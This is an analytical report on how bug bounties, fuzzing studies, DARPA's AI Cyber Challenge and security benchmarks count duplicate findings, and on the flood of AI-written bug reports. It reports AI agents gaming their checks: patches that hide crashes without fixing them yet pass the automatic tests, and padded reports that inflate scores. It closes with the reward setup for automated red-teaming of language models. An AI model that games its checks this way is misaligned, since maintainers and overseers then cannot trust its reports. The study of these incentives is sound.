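| Share of full points collected | Formula printed by Cantina | 0.9 rule | 0.85 rule |
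|---|---|---|---|
| Sole finder, one name | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sole finder, two names | 111% | 90% | 85% |
| One rival, one name | 56% | 45% | 43% |
| One rival, two names | 77% | 54% | 48% |

A participant usually doesn't know whether there is a rival. If there is at most one, filing under a second name gains 9 percentage points when the rival exists and loses 10 when there is none, so it pays on average only if the chance of a rival is above about 53%. Some contests remove this uncertainty by judging reports while the contest is still running. In Drastic Watermelon's example, a participant learns that a flaw already has three reports, including their own, and raises their points from 2.7 to 3.9 by filing two more.

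An even steeper reduction would help, because with a factor of one half, adding a name would always cut the value of each copy by more than half, so doubling the number of copies could never make up for it. But three people who found the flaw independently would then get about 8% each. Even under Code4rena's milder rule, members of large groups receive very little. In its sample calculation, the sole finder of one severe flaw receives about $4,800, while the best-paid of 19 people who reported another receives about $22.

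These percentages refer to points, but payouts also depend on what else people find. If the shared flaw is the only one found in the contest, reducing its points has no effect because the participants still divide the entire pot. Two honest finders get half each, but if one of them also submits under a second name, that finder gets two thirds, whatever the reduction factor. The formulas protect best when each flaw accounts for only a small part of the total points.

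Other ways of sharing prizes have similar problems. On AgentArena, AI programs compete to find flaws. The platform's *Reward Distribution* gives a severe flaw a starting weight of 16 and subtracts 1 for each duplicate. If every copy kept the reduced weight, a sole finder who filed twice would raise their total from 16 to 30. If the copies split that weight, filing twice would lower a sole finder's total to 15 but raise the total of someone with one rival from 7.5 to 9.3. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) studies contests in which entrants take turns improving on a record. It proves that a participant can still gain by using several identities, whether everyone past a reachable threshold gets an equal share or only the top few win prizes.

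Participants who want to cheat also face practical obstacles. Some platforms ask for identity documents or tax details, and judges may notice that six supposedly separate participants always find the same flaws and write alike. Drastic Watermelon thinks these obstacles protect the contests better than the formulas do.

### What is known about the rules, and who applies them

There is little direct evidence on which unit rule works best. Laszka, Zhao and colleagues, in *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs*, collected the rules of 111 programmes on HackerOne in January 2016. In a regression on the 54 programmes with enough data, those that stated how they treated duplicates had resolved about 47 more bugs than those that did not, with a standard error of 22. The regression adjusted for average bounty, programme age, the popularity of the company's website and several other features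 of the rules.

A company that takes its programme seriously may both write clearer rules and fix more bugs, so the clause may not have caused the difference. Laszka and colleagues also recorded only whether a programme had a duplicate clause, so their results are a reason to publish some rule but don't show whether Bugcrowd's or HackerOne's is better.

In July 2024 Google raised its top bug bounties by up to 200%. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, found that the programme then received about 13 more bugs a month, a rise of 37%. The evidence for an effect on the total is inconclusive, but the number of high-value bugs clearly rose. Simple splitting could have inflated a count of raw reports, but it is unlikely to explain this increase because the study counted bugs only after Google's engineers had merged those with the same underlying problem.

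Researchers complain that "same root cause" gives companies an excuse to underpay. The closest evidence comes from *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), a survey in which 159 bug hunters rated the difficulties of their work. Lower rewards than expected, for instance after a company downgraded a flaw's severity, ranked second of 16 difficulties, just behind slow or missing responses. Having too many reports marked as duplicates ranked fifth. The survey didn't measure whether those decisions were wrong, and people who have lost a bounty aren't neutral judges of them.

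But the platforms evidently take the risk seriously. Bugcrowd calls it misguided to pay for one of ten SQL injections and mark the other nine as duplicates, and Anderson warns that unexplained duplicate decisions may drive good researchers to other programmes. The company sees the code, decides what counts as a fix and saves money whenever it treats two reports as one, while the researcher usually sees only the website from outside.

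After the company repairs the first flaw, researchers can apply the fix test themselves by retrying the attacks it dismissed as duplicates. Any that still work probably had a different cause, and Bugcrowd treats a flaw that survives a supposedly general fix as new. But if the company repairs all ten before anyone can retest them, the researcher can't tell whether it made one change or ten. To settle the question, the company would have to apply the first fix alone and run the other nine attacks against it. It has little reason to do this, since the result could only increase what it owes.

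## AI-written bug reports and the cost of filing

During 2025, open-source projects and companies began to receive large numbers of AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist or did no harm. The main reason was probably that AI had made reports much easier to produce.

### When a weak report is worth sending

Suppose a company pays *p* for each report it accepts, and a researcher thinks a particular report has probability *q* of being accepted. The report earns *qp* on average. If filing it costs *c*, it is worth filing when *qp* > *c*, or *q* > *c*/*p*.

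A researcher who needs four hours to check a suspected bug and write it up, and who values an hour at $50, spends $200 worth of time on the report. If the bounty is $500, filing is profitable only when the chance of acceptance is above 40%. If a language model writes the report for $1 of computing, the break-even chance falls to 0.2%, and filing is profitable on average even if only 1 report in 100 is accepted.

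The security company Sophos has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 reports it has received since 2017, or 19%, according to its *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*. With that chance of earning a $500 bounty, someone who spends $200 to file a report loses about $105 on average, but someone who spends $1 gains about $94.

A person still has to read an AI-written bug report. Elastic, which makes search software, says in *Agents vs. agents* that a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report. At 45 minutes and $100 an hour, each report costs $75 to review. If each report has a 0.2% chance of being right, the company has to read about 500 to find one flaw, which takes 375 hours and costs $37,500.

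If a genuine flaw is worth $5,000 to the company before it pays the bounty, reading a report is worthwhile only when the chance that it describes a genuine flaw is above 75/4,500, or 1.7%. Reports with a chance between 0.2% and 1.7% earn money for the sender on average but lose money for the company. The company can't identify these reports without reading them, and good reports wait in the same queue.

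Bugcrowd linked a number of accounts to security firms that sent thin reports from several accounts and appeared to be using its verdicts to teach their AI systems what a valid finding looks like. A lower bounty would hardly discourage these firms, because even a rejection gives them useful training data.

### The end of curl's bounty

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, started a bounty with HackerOne in April 2019. It led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost a little over $100,000.

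For years, more than 15% of the reports described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, Stenberg wrote in a post quoted in Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*. The false reports had also become harder to dismiss, because they were long, detailed and plausible at first. When Stenberg asked a question, some reporters passed it to the AI and pasted back the answer.

In May 2025, Stenberg wrote that curl had not yet seen one valid report made with AI help (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). He began banning anyone who sent AI-generated junk, and said he would charge them for the wasted time if he could. In early 2026, the project received seven reports within 16 hours, none of which identified a vulnerability. It ended the bounty on 31 January. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said the bounty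 gave people too strong a reason to find and make up problems.

Companies with more staff had the same problem. Elastic received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. At 45 minutes each, they would keep one engineer busy full time for those six months. In March, Bugcrowd said its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks, not counting legitimate reports from researchers using traditional methods.

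HackerOne's figures for that month are less discouraging. Rice (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, counted 46,947 submissions, 76% more than a year earlier, and found that about 25% were still valid. Valid reports therefore rose from roughly 6,700 to 11,700 a month, and the others from roughly 20,000 to 35,000.

### When the reports became good

curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March 2026, still without paying, after a month of taking reports on GitHub. The reports that now arrived were much better. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the confirmed share at 15–16%, as high as before the flood, while reports were coming in at about double the 2025 rate. Nearly all of them involved AI. Maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

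Asked what curl had done differently, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), credited changes in the tools and said the project had changed nothing. Ending the bounty may still have kept some weak reports away, since Bugcrowd, whose clients did pay, was complaining about thin evidence in the same month. But it plainly didn't reduce the number of reports. A researcher can still earn a public credit and a CVE identifier from curl, and that small gain in reputation is enough reason to file a report when filing takes almost no effort.

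Better reports also made more work. A maintainer can close a false report once somebody has disproved it. If the report is true, the maintainer has to judge how serious the flaw is, write a patch, work out when the bug entered the code and write an advisory (Stenberg, 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*). By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on them.

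The curl project took no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg (2026) called this possibly its best decision in a long while. The maintainers recovered, no emergency arose, and no worried company bought a support contract. He also admitted that nobody could yet know whether attackers had benefited. Since 26 October, curl has asked researchers to report minor flaws in public, where more people can help fix them, though this gives attackers a little more time to use them.

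HackerOne's customers have fallen behind as well. Rice reports that in March they were fixing only 19% more flaws than a year earlier, and according to HackerOne (2026), the number of valid reports still open rose by 131% between 2024 and 2026. A company that already has more known flaws than it can fix gains little from another valid report unless the new flaw is more serious, but with a flat bounty it still pays full price for the report.

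### False, trivial and split reports

A project can have a low share of valid vulnerability reports even when many of the others describe real faults. During 2026, about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports described what Stenberg calls "just a bug", a fault with no effect on security. These reports lower the confirmed share, although the project often fixes the bug.

In November, Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl 45 vulnerability reports at the project's request. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and the remaining report was wrong and proposed a fix that would have created the flaw it described. Overall, 91% of the reports identified a real problem, and 11% identified a vulnerability. The 11% figure depends partly on how serious a bug must be for curl to count it as a vulnerability, and the project had recently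 decided to reject more of the least serious cases.

HackerOne's 25% figure likewise compares valid reports with all others, including duplicates, spam and harmless findings. Elastic's 1,390 is the total number of submissions, and Bugcrowd's 334% is the growth of a queue. Bugcrowd judged many of those reports weak because they had thin evidence and repeated templates, but it did not say how many were false and how many were trivial.

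None of these figures measures splitting. Each part of a split report describes a real flaw, so a platform will count it as valid or, if somebody notices the shared cause, as a duplicate. Lower filing costs should make splitting more common. If a platform pays $100 for a minor flaw, someone who reports a second symptom separately loses $100 when a report costs $200 to file, and gains $99 when it costs $1. But a fall in the share of valid reports is not evidence that splitting has increased, because undetected splitting would raise that share.

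### Smaller prizes and deposits

Michael Daniel, head of the industry group Cyber Threat Alliance, told Computer Weekly that companies should respond to the larger supply of bug reports by cutting bounties. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bounties, pointed out that any payment may be enough to attract cheap AI labour. The break-even calculation supports her point. It also suggests that a lower bounty first drives away the reporters companies want to keep, and that a deposit senders lose if their report is rejected does not have this effect.

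With a deposit *d*, filing pays when *qp* − (1 − *q*)*d* > *c*, so *q* must exceed (*c* + *d*)/(*p* + *d*).

| Rule | Break-even chance, $1 report | Break-even chance, $200 report |
|---|---|---|
| $500 bounty | 0.2% | 40% |
| $100 bounty | 1% | never worth filing |
| $500 bounty, $10 deposit | 2.2% | 41% |
| $500 bounty, $50 deposit | 9.3% | 45% |

If the bounty is cut to $100, a report that costs $1 to produce still breaks even with a 1 in 100 chance of earning it, but a researcher who puts in four hours of work gives up. Ending payment altogether also discourages these researchers. Stenberg saw the bounty as a way to attract full-time experts who would otherwise spend their time on projects that pay.

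In the earlier example, a $10 deposit would stop the reports that the company loses money by reading, and would barely affect careful ones. A fee on every report would do much the same, but people who file good reports would have to pay it too. Scores can also work like a deposit. DARPA, the US military's research agency, reduced the scores of inaccurate teams in its contest for bug-finding programs.

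Cantina already takes deposits. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026) report in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* that it keeps the money for spam and low-effort AI reports but refunds it when it rejects a report made in good faith. Researchers have to trust Cantina to tell the difference, and those without an ordinary bank account may find it hard to pay. Deposits also don't discourage splitting, because someone who files five valid parts of one flaw as separate reports gets all five deposits back.

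### Proof, limits and automated triage

Since May 2026 GitHub has required a working demonstration of each bug reported to its own programme. This makes reports harder to file, but a demonstration that runs also saves the reader time. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) predicts that reward programmes will increasingly pay for well-documented evidence instead of suspicions, and takes Google's recent changes for Android and Chrome as a sign of this.

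AI can also write the demonstration, though not always correctly. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, mostly about ordinary bugs rather than security flaws. Reports that involved AI were more complete than others from the same project and quarter, but maintainers were no more likely to confirm them. In a small sample, maintainers rejected 24% of the AI-generated reproducers, which are instructions or code meant to trigger the bug, compared with 5% of the others.

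Demanding proof can also be a mistake. Oyama and colleagues cite the security company GitGuardian, which reported leaked private keys but got no bounty because the triagers (the staff who sort incoming reports) wanted proof that the keys worked. GitGuardian would have had to break into someone's system to provide it.

Per-person limits work only if a platform can identify each person. Immunefi, a platform for blockchain software, lets a new researcher file one report a day until one of their reports earns a payment. Someone with ten accounts can file ten a day, so Bugcrowd now checks identities before people can submit to its managed bounty programmes and slows down accounts with poor records. Strict limits also encourage researchers to merge several bugs into one report.

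Automated triage reduces the work of reading reports but doesn't make them harder to file. Elastic's system analyses a typical report for about $2, and a second AI review challenges the result before an engineer decides. The system agreed with past human decisions on 85% of 764 reports. That figure overstates its ability, since Elastic's analysts spend most of their time on reports they end up closing, and a program that rejected everything would also agree with them fairly often. In tuning on a smaller sample, people had accepted only 68% of the reports the system favoured.

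The system also requires stronger evidence for types of flaw that Elastic has rarely accepted, which saves time but puts genuine but unusual findings at a disadvantage. Elastic says the system still needs to handle reports containing several vulnerabilities better, so for now it probably suits researchers who file each one separately.

According to Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, HackerOne's report volume in the third quarter of 2026 was 130% higher than a year earlier, and AI agents now process nearly half of it. The agents close clear spam, duplicates and harmless findings without waiting for a person. Lee says they are at least as accurate as human analysts on these simple cases. In many cases, then, a program now decides whether two reports describe the same flaw, though a researcher who comments on a closed report gets a human review.

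### Are newcomers shut out?

Reputation thresholds are harder on newcomers than the other rules are. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, received over 30 reports in the month to 15 January 2026, more than its security team could handle. The project's *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) set a minimum of 1.0 on Signal, HackerOne's score for the quality of a researcher's past reports. Since 19 February, people without a score have been unable to submit reports to Node.js through HackerOne, though they can contact the security team through a chat service.

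A newcomer can build a record elsewhere, such as in HackerOne's vulnerability disclosure programmes, which generally pay nothing and remain open without an identity check. But the newcomer would have to work unpaid first, and if every programme demanded a record, nobody could earn one. Penalties for failure can also affect honest beginners. Bugcrowd reviews accounts after ten invalid reports in a row. Someone with Sophos's 19% chance of payment on each report would have about a one-in-eight chance of going unpaid for ten in a row, though some unpaid reports are duplicates rather than invalid.

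The platforms don't report in their announcements how many capable people have given up. Oyama and colleagues modelled what would happen if many did. In their model, researchers and attackers race to find the same serious flaws, but the platform's rules burden only the researchers. The number of expert researchers falls from about 26 to 9 in their main example. The company then saves on bounties and on reading reports but suffers more attacks, so it gains only if handling reports was expensive enough before. Companies with the most to lose from an attack need the largest savings to benefit.

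The model uses illustrative numbers and contains no junk reports, so it leaves out the main benefit of the rules. It still shows why a platform might miss the harm. As rivals leave, each remaining researcher is more often the first to find a serious flaw, so the average success rate rises even though researchers report fewer flaws in total.

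## Scoring machines that find vulnerabilities

A person who finds two attacks on a website often has some idea whether they exploit the same flaw. An automated tool can produce thousands of attacks on one flaw in a day, so anyone who scores the tool by its findings needs a rule that a program can apply to decide what counts as one finding.

### One flaw, thousands of crashes

Fuzzing is a common way to look for software flaws automatically. A program called a fuzzer runs the software repeatedly on altered inputs and keeps those that make it crash. Suppose the software sets aside room for 64 characters and never checks the length of what it receives. Any longer input may crash it, so the fuzzer can collect more crashing inputs the longer it runs, even though the developer could stop them all by adding one length check.

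Researchers compare fuzzers by the number of bugs they find, which requires grouping crashes that share a root cause. The popular fuzzer AFL groups crashes by coverage, recording which jumps the program made between blocks of code before it crashed. AFL counts a crash as "unique" if the run included a jump that no earlier crash had made, or lacked one that all earlier crashes had made. Suppose a program branches on whether its input begins with "a", and both branches then call the same function, which always crashes. The program has one bug, but AFL counts two unique crashes.

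Another method, stack hashing, lists the most recent function calls that were still unfinished when the program crashed, often three to five of them, and treats crashes with the same list as one bug. Suppose a function called *format* damages a piece of text and passes it to *prepare*, which passes it to *output*, where the program crashes. The functions *f* and *g* both call *format*. With three calls, every crash gives the list *output*, *prepare*, *format*, so the method correctly counts one bug. With five, the list also includes *f* or *g*, so the method counts two. With two, the list leaves out *format*, so the method would merge this bug with any other that crashes in *output* when *prepare* calls it.

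Some tools compute both a coarse and a fine hash for each crash. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes a "major" hash built from function names alone and a "minor" one that adds line numbers. The survey also reports no known direct test of the assumption that similar crashes come from similar bugs.

Grouping crashing inputs by patch is more reliable, but it requires a fix. The method applies the fix test from bug bounties, and a computer can run the test by trying each input on the repaired program. If the fix addresses more than one bug, the method will group those bugs together.

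In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees and colleagues used patches to check the other two methods. They ran AFL and a faster variant, AFLFast, on an old version of *cxxfilt*, a small tool that makes the names in compiled C++ programs readable. This gave them 57,142 crashing inputs. They then built 812 versions of the program from its later history and ran every input on every version to see which change stopped each crash. Nine fixes stopped the crashes for all but about a hundred of the inputs.

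| Unit | Count | Count per bug |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with a new coverage profile | 57,044 | about 6,300 |
| Stack hash (three most recent calls) | 595 | 66 |
| Bug, identified by its fix | 9 | 1 |

These totals pool many separate runs, and the ratios would differ somewhat within a single run. Stack hashing came much closer than coverage to the actual number of bugs, but it also grouped different bugs together, with about 16% of the hashes matching more than one bug. One bug, which only two inputs triggered, had no hash of its own, so a researcher relying on stack hashes could have discarded it as a duplicate.

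The choice of unit also affected how clearly AFLFast outperformed AFL. AFLFast produced many more unique crashes, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 10⁻¹⁰). It found only slightly more bugs, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.066).

Klees and colleagues studied only one program this way, and their count required some judgement. They split one change to *cxxfilt*, which combined several repairs, into five by hand. Someone else might have counted eight bugs or eleven, but the difference would hardly matter compared with 57,044.

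### How DARPA scored the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, asked teams to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Most systems combined fuzzers with large language models. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the final using the organisers' database, the teams' code and discussions with all seven finalists. The systems ran for about 143 hours on 48 scored challenges. These contained 63 known flaws, most of which the organisers had written. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

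DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out what a system could earn:

- A proof of vulnerability, which is an input that reliably crashes the program, earned up to 2 points.
- A patch that stopped the crashes and left the program working earned up to 6 points.
- The organisers sent out reports of suspected flaws, some of them false. A correct verdict on one earned up to 1 point.
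- A bundle linked findings about the same flaw. A correct link between a proof and a patch earned half their combined value, and including one of the organisers' reports added up to 3 points. If any link was wrong, the system lost points instead.

Proofs, patches and verdicts lost value steadily, falling to half at the deadline. A system that immediately proved a flaw, patched it and linked the two earned 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points. If the proof and the patch were both good but belonged to different flaws, linking them subtracted 4 points, leaving the system with 4. The weights reflect how much time a submission saves or wastes for a developer, who can use a patch directly but still has to investigate a crash.

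DARPA gave credit for only one proof per flaw. To identify duplicates, the organisers compared the crashes and tested the proofs against patches. They had written most of the flaws, so they had those patches from the start, unlike companies that run bug bounties.

Only the last proof of each flaw counted, so a system that sent one proof immediately and another halfway through the challenge earned 1.5 points instead of 2. Duplicates did not otherwise lower the score, and they helped the organisers test patches. A patch earned points only if it stopped every known crash from the flaw, including crashes that rival teams had found, so a proof that revealed no new flaw might still expose an incomplete repair.

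DARPA treated surplus patches more strictly, counting them as inaccurate along with wrong patches and proofs that didn't work. It then multiplied the system's points on each challenge by

AM = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴,

where *r* is the share of submissions that were accurate. With 10 accurate submissions and 1 inaccurate one, 1 − *r* is 1/11, and the system loses less than 0.01% of its points. With 10 of each it loses about 6%, and with 10 accurate and 30 inaccurate it loses about 32%.

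This penalty is lenient. Suppose a system has 10 accurate submissions worth 40 points in total and is considering a doubtful patch worth 6. If it has made no mistakes so far, a wrong patch lowers its score by about 0.003 points, so the patch is worth sending at almost any chance of success. The chance needed to break even rises as mistakes accumulate, but peaks at about 8% after 15 to 20 of them, then falls because the system has fewer points left to lose. At 8%, a maintainer would receive about eleven bad patches for every good one and would probably stop reading them.

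The rules also rewarded systems for dividing up repairs. A valid patch earned 6 points however many flaws it fixed, so one patch for five flaws earned 6 points, while five separate patches earned up to 30. This was at least partly deliberate, since DARPA's procedure for choosing which patches to score favoured more specific ones. Dividing a repair was risky, though, when a system had no information about how the organisers had counted the flaws. If they had counted five crashes as one flaw, a patch that stopped only one of the crashes didn't fix the flaw and earned nothing.

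### How the competing systems responded

All seven systems removed duplicate proofs before submitting, using stack traces, hashes of the inputs or similar signatures. Theori and Fuzzing Brain also had language models group proofs that looked different but were equivalent. All seven systems then submitted proofs as soon as possible, which made sense because a proof's value fell over time and a duplicate did not reduce accuracy.

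Patches required more care, so four systems looked for the smallest set that would stop every crash they knew of. Suppose patch A stops crashes 1 to 4, patch B stops 4 to 6, and patch C stops 2 and 3. A and B cover everything, so the system holds back C. This is cautious, since C might have earned another 6 points if crashes 2 and 3 came from a separate flaw. Shellphish's system also waited at least an hour before submitting so that it could choose a better set, although the delay lost it some of the reward for speed.

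| Team | Sought smallest patch set | Patches counted | Accurate | Score before penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Yes | 37 | 84% | 393.2 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | Yes | 24 | 79% | 220.0 | 219.4 |
| Theori | No | 63 | 32% | 227.0 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | No | 60 | 23% | 167.2 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | Yes | 11 | 100% | 136.0 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Yes | 4 | 75% | 105.3 | 105.0 |
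| Lacrosse | No | 3 | 33% | 10.7 | 9.6 |

The accuracy penalty moved Trail of Bits past Theori into second place. Theori was 7 points ahead before the penalty and 8.7 behind after it. Theori's system had 20 accurate patches and 43 inaccurate ones, while Trail of Bits's had 19 and 5. Even so, the penalty lowered Theori's score by only 16.3 points, less than the value of three patches submitted promptly.

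The four systems that sought the smallest set were at least 75% accurate, and the other three were at most 33% accurate. Those three were also the only ones that submitted patches for suspected flaws they had not managed to prove, so the method may not be the reason for the gap. Zhang and colleagues trace most of Theori's and Fuzzing Brain's bad patches to bursts on one or two challenges, and think the likely cause was generating patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. There were only seven teams, two of which submitted fewer than five patches, so there is too little data to tell these explanations apart.

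The final scores are also weak evidence of which system was best at finding flaws. Trail of Bits's and Theori's systems nearly stopped scoring partway through, probably because one challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space. Team Atlanta's system kept working throughout, which accounts for much of its lead.

Lacrosse's system failed early when its main scheduling computer ran out of memory. After that, its only output was more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. At a flat 2 points per valid proof, these would have earned over 2,400 points, about six times the winning score. Under DARPA's rules, the system earned 1.5 points for all its proofs in the final. Flat scoring would have rewarded the malfunction as much as a deliberate attempt to inflate the count.

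Some systems lost points by merging flaws that the organisers had counted separately. One challenge, based on the network tool *shadowsocks*, contained five memory overflows in the same function that differed only by line number. Systems that grouped crashes by function treated them as one. Another challenge, based on the PDF library *pdfbox*, had four flaws that made the program run for too long. These leave almost identical traces, so grouping by crash tended to merge them too.

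DARPA counted five flaws in *shadowsocks*, which is debatable because all five repeat the same mistake. Some systems recognised the pattern and fixed every instance together, including ones they had no proof of. HackerOne would probably call this a systemic issue and pay for three reports plus a bonus. DARPA's count rewards a system for distinguishing the places where a developer has to change the code, which seems reasonable, but a developer would probably want all five in one report.

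Deduplication also doesn't help if the units are bad. Zhang and colleagues separately tested Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, with a model from early 2025 on the contest's flaws. Human reviewers rejected 20 of its 53 patches that passed every automatic check. Some hid the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did in ways the tests didn't cover. A score based only on the automatic checks would have overstated the number of good patches by about 60%.

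The contest does not show whether an AI agent rewarded at a flat rate per finding would learn to split its findings. Its rules gave no credit for duplicate proofs, and DARPA could disqualify a team for exploiting the scoring. The teams also knew the rules and wrote most of their submission strategies in advance, so the removal of duplicates mainly shows how engineers respond to a scoring rule. To test for splitting, researchers would have to train or prompt the same agent under two reward rules and count the root causes behind its reports.

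### Headline counts and CVE entries

By 2026, companies were announcing how many bugs their AI systems had found in widely used software. These figures are hard to compare because the companies count different things.

In April 2026 Mozilla released Firefox 150, with fixes for 271 security bugs it had found using Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic. But Mozilla's security advisory for the release (Mozilla, 2026) listed only 43 CVE entries. Three of those entries credited researchers using Claude, for bugs that were not among the 271.

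Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains the gap. A bug reported by an outsider normally gets its own CVE entry, while Mozilla groups the bugs it finds itself into bulk entries. Firefox 150 had three bulk entries, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs, 316 in total. Those 316 include the 271; Mozilla found the rest by other means. The 43 entries therefore represent about 356 bugs.

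The same 271 bugs would probably have received 271 entries if outside researchers had reported them one by one. The bulk entries also seem to combine bugs that the CVE programme's own test would separate, since Mozilla's developers could presumably have fixed most of them independently. Some other browser makers create no entries for bugs they find themselves. Counting CVE entries is therefore a poor way to compare browsers' safety or to judge how much AI has contributed.

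A count of repaired bugs is more informative. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. An increase that large is very unlikely to come from a change in how Mozilla divides bugs, though the total still gives every bug the same weight, whatever its severity. Of the 271 bugs, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla usually bases a high rating on the kind of crash, because it generally doesn't check whether an attacker could exploit the bug. In most cases an attacker would need to combine several bugs to take over the browser.

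Anthropic also uses its models to search other open-source projects, and publishes a count for each stage of the process. Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for 2 November:

| What Anthropic counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws flagged by its models | 37,966 |
| Findings reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Findings those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Findings reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
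| Findings maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Findings patched | 629 |
| CVE entries and GitHub advisories | 733 |

The number of candidates, 37,966, is 60 times the number patched, and neither is a good estimate of how many real flaws the models found. The candidates include false alarms and possible duplicates. The number patched is low partly because maintainers need time to write repairs. The reviewing firms' 94% confirmation rate shouldn't be applied to all the candidates, because Anthropic sends the most serious-looking ones for review first. More than 3,200 of the reported findings went to maintainers without outside review.

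The firms' count of confirmed findings also includes bugs that someone else had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. A bug bounty program would treat the already reported bugs among the 6,009 as duplicates and pay nothing for them.

There are more advisories than patched flaws partly because one finding can receive both a CVE entry and a GitHub advisory, or even two CVE entries. A finding about the operating system FreeBSD has two CVE entries, and its title names two separate faults, so Anthropic apparently grouped faults that the CVE programme counted separately. A finding about *open62541*, a library for industrial equipment, also has two CVE entries, but both have the same title. Dividing the number of CVE entries by the number of findings would be misleading in either case.

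In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck compared an earlier version of these figures with Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. He counted 202 findings marked as fixed in the ledger and 247 marked as withdrawn or duplicate, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as patched. He took the withdrawals as a reason to doubt the confirmation rate, which was then 91%. His doubt is fair, but a withdrawn finding may have been real and already known, so the withdrawals don't show how many of the confirmed findings were false.

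His comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. In May, Anthropic reported that outside reviewers had checked 1,752 findings its model had rated high or critical, and had confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. A payer who set prices by the model's own severity ratings would therefore often overpay, even if every finding were real and distinct.

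### Benchmarks that score in money

Bug bounties show what each flaw was worth to the company that paid for it. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses them to test AI agents on 25 real software systems, with 40 flaws that had earned bounties of between $10 and $30,485. An agent can try to detect each flaw without being told where it is, exploit it from a description, or patch it.

A plain count would score the $10 flaw and the $30,485 flaw the same. With up to three attempts per task, two versions of OpenAI's Codex agent each patched 36 of the 40 flaws. Their patches were worth totals of $14,152 and $14,422, each less than half the largest single award. The best detection score was five flaws, worth $3,720. These scores date from May 2025, and current agents are far more capable.

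To decide whether an agent has detected a flaw, BountyBench runs the agent's attack on several versions of the software. The attack must succeed on the original and fail on at least one version in which a known flaw has been repaired. This test again groups attacks by patch, and it also identifies which flaw the agent found.

The agent can't gain by splitting, because the list of flaws and their prices is fixed in advance. But the list and prices still depend on how the companies counted flaws. If a company paid separately for five symptoms of one mistake, a benchmark built from its payments could contain five tasks where a stricter company's would contain one. A fixed list also makes it hard to reward new discoveries. BountyBench accepts an attack that visibly damages the running system, for example by deleting data or making a server unavailable, but an unlisted flaw with less visible effects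 may earn nothing.

A fixed list doesn't prevent padding unless the scoring also penalizes wrong answers. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) describes a benchmark of 120 known flaws in smart contracts, the blockchain programs that audit contests usually examine. In its detection test, a language model reads the agent's report and measures recall, the share of the listed flaws that the report identifies. False alarms don't lower recall, so if a contract has three listed flaws, an agent that names those three gets the same score as one that names them along with 97 imaginary ones.

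EVMBench's exploitation test avoids this problem by checking what happened on a simulated blockchain, such as how much an account balance changed. Ignoring transaction fees, stealing 100 coins in one transaction changes the balance by the same amount as stealing 10 coins in each of ten transactions, so an agent can't change a balance-based score by dividing the theft. Payments for marginal value likewise add up to the same total however a submitter divides the work.

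## Automated red-teaming: paying for each successful attack

When a language model answers a question that its developers trained it to refuse, there is no account balance to check and usually no single line of code to repair. Whoever pays for successful attacks therefore has little evidence for deciding whether two attacks exploit the same weakness. Developers face the same problem when they train another AI model to do the attacking.

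### How a reward for success narrows the attacks

Automated red-teaming usually involves three models. An attacker writes a prompt *x*, the target produces a response *y*, and a judge scores how harmful the response is. That score, *R*(*y*), is the attacker's reward in reinforcement learning. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, describe the usual training objective as the average of

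*R*(*y*) − β*D*,

where *D* measures how far the attacker has drifted from an ordinary language model and β sets the penalty for drifting. The penalty discourages gibberish.

This formula doesn't reward variety. Suppose three attacks succeed 90%, 80% and 30% of the time. An attacker that uses them equally often succeeds 67% of the time, while one that always uses the first succeeds 90%. Even if all three worked equally well, repeating one would earn as much as using them all. Training therefore reinforces the first few attacks that work.

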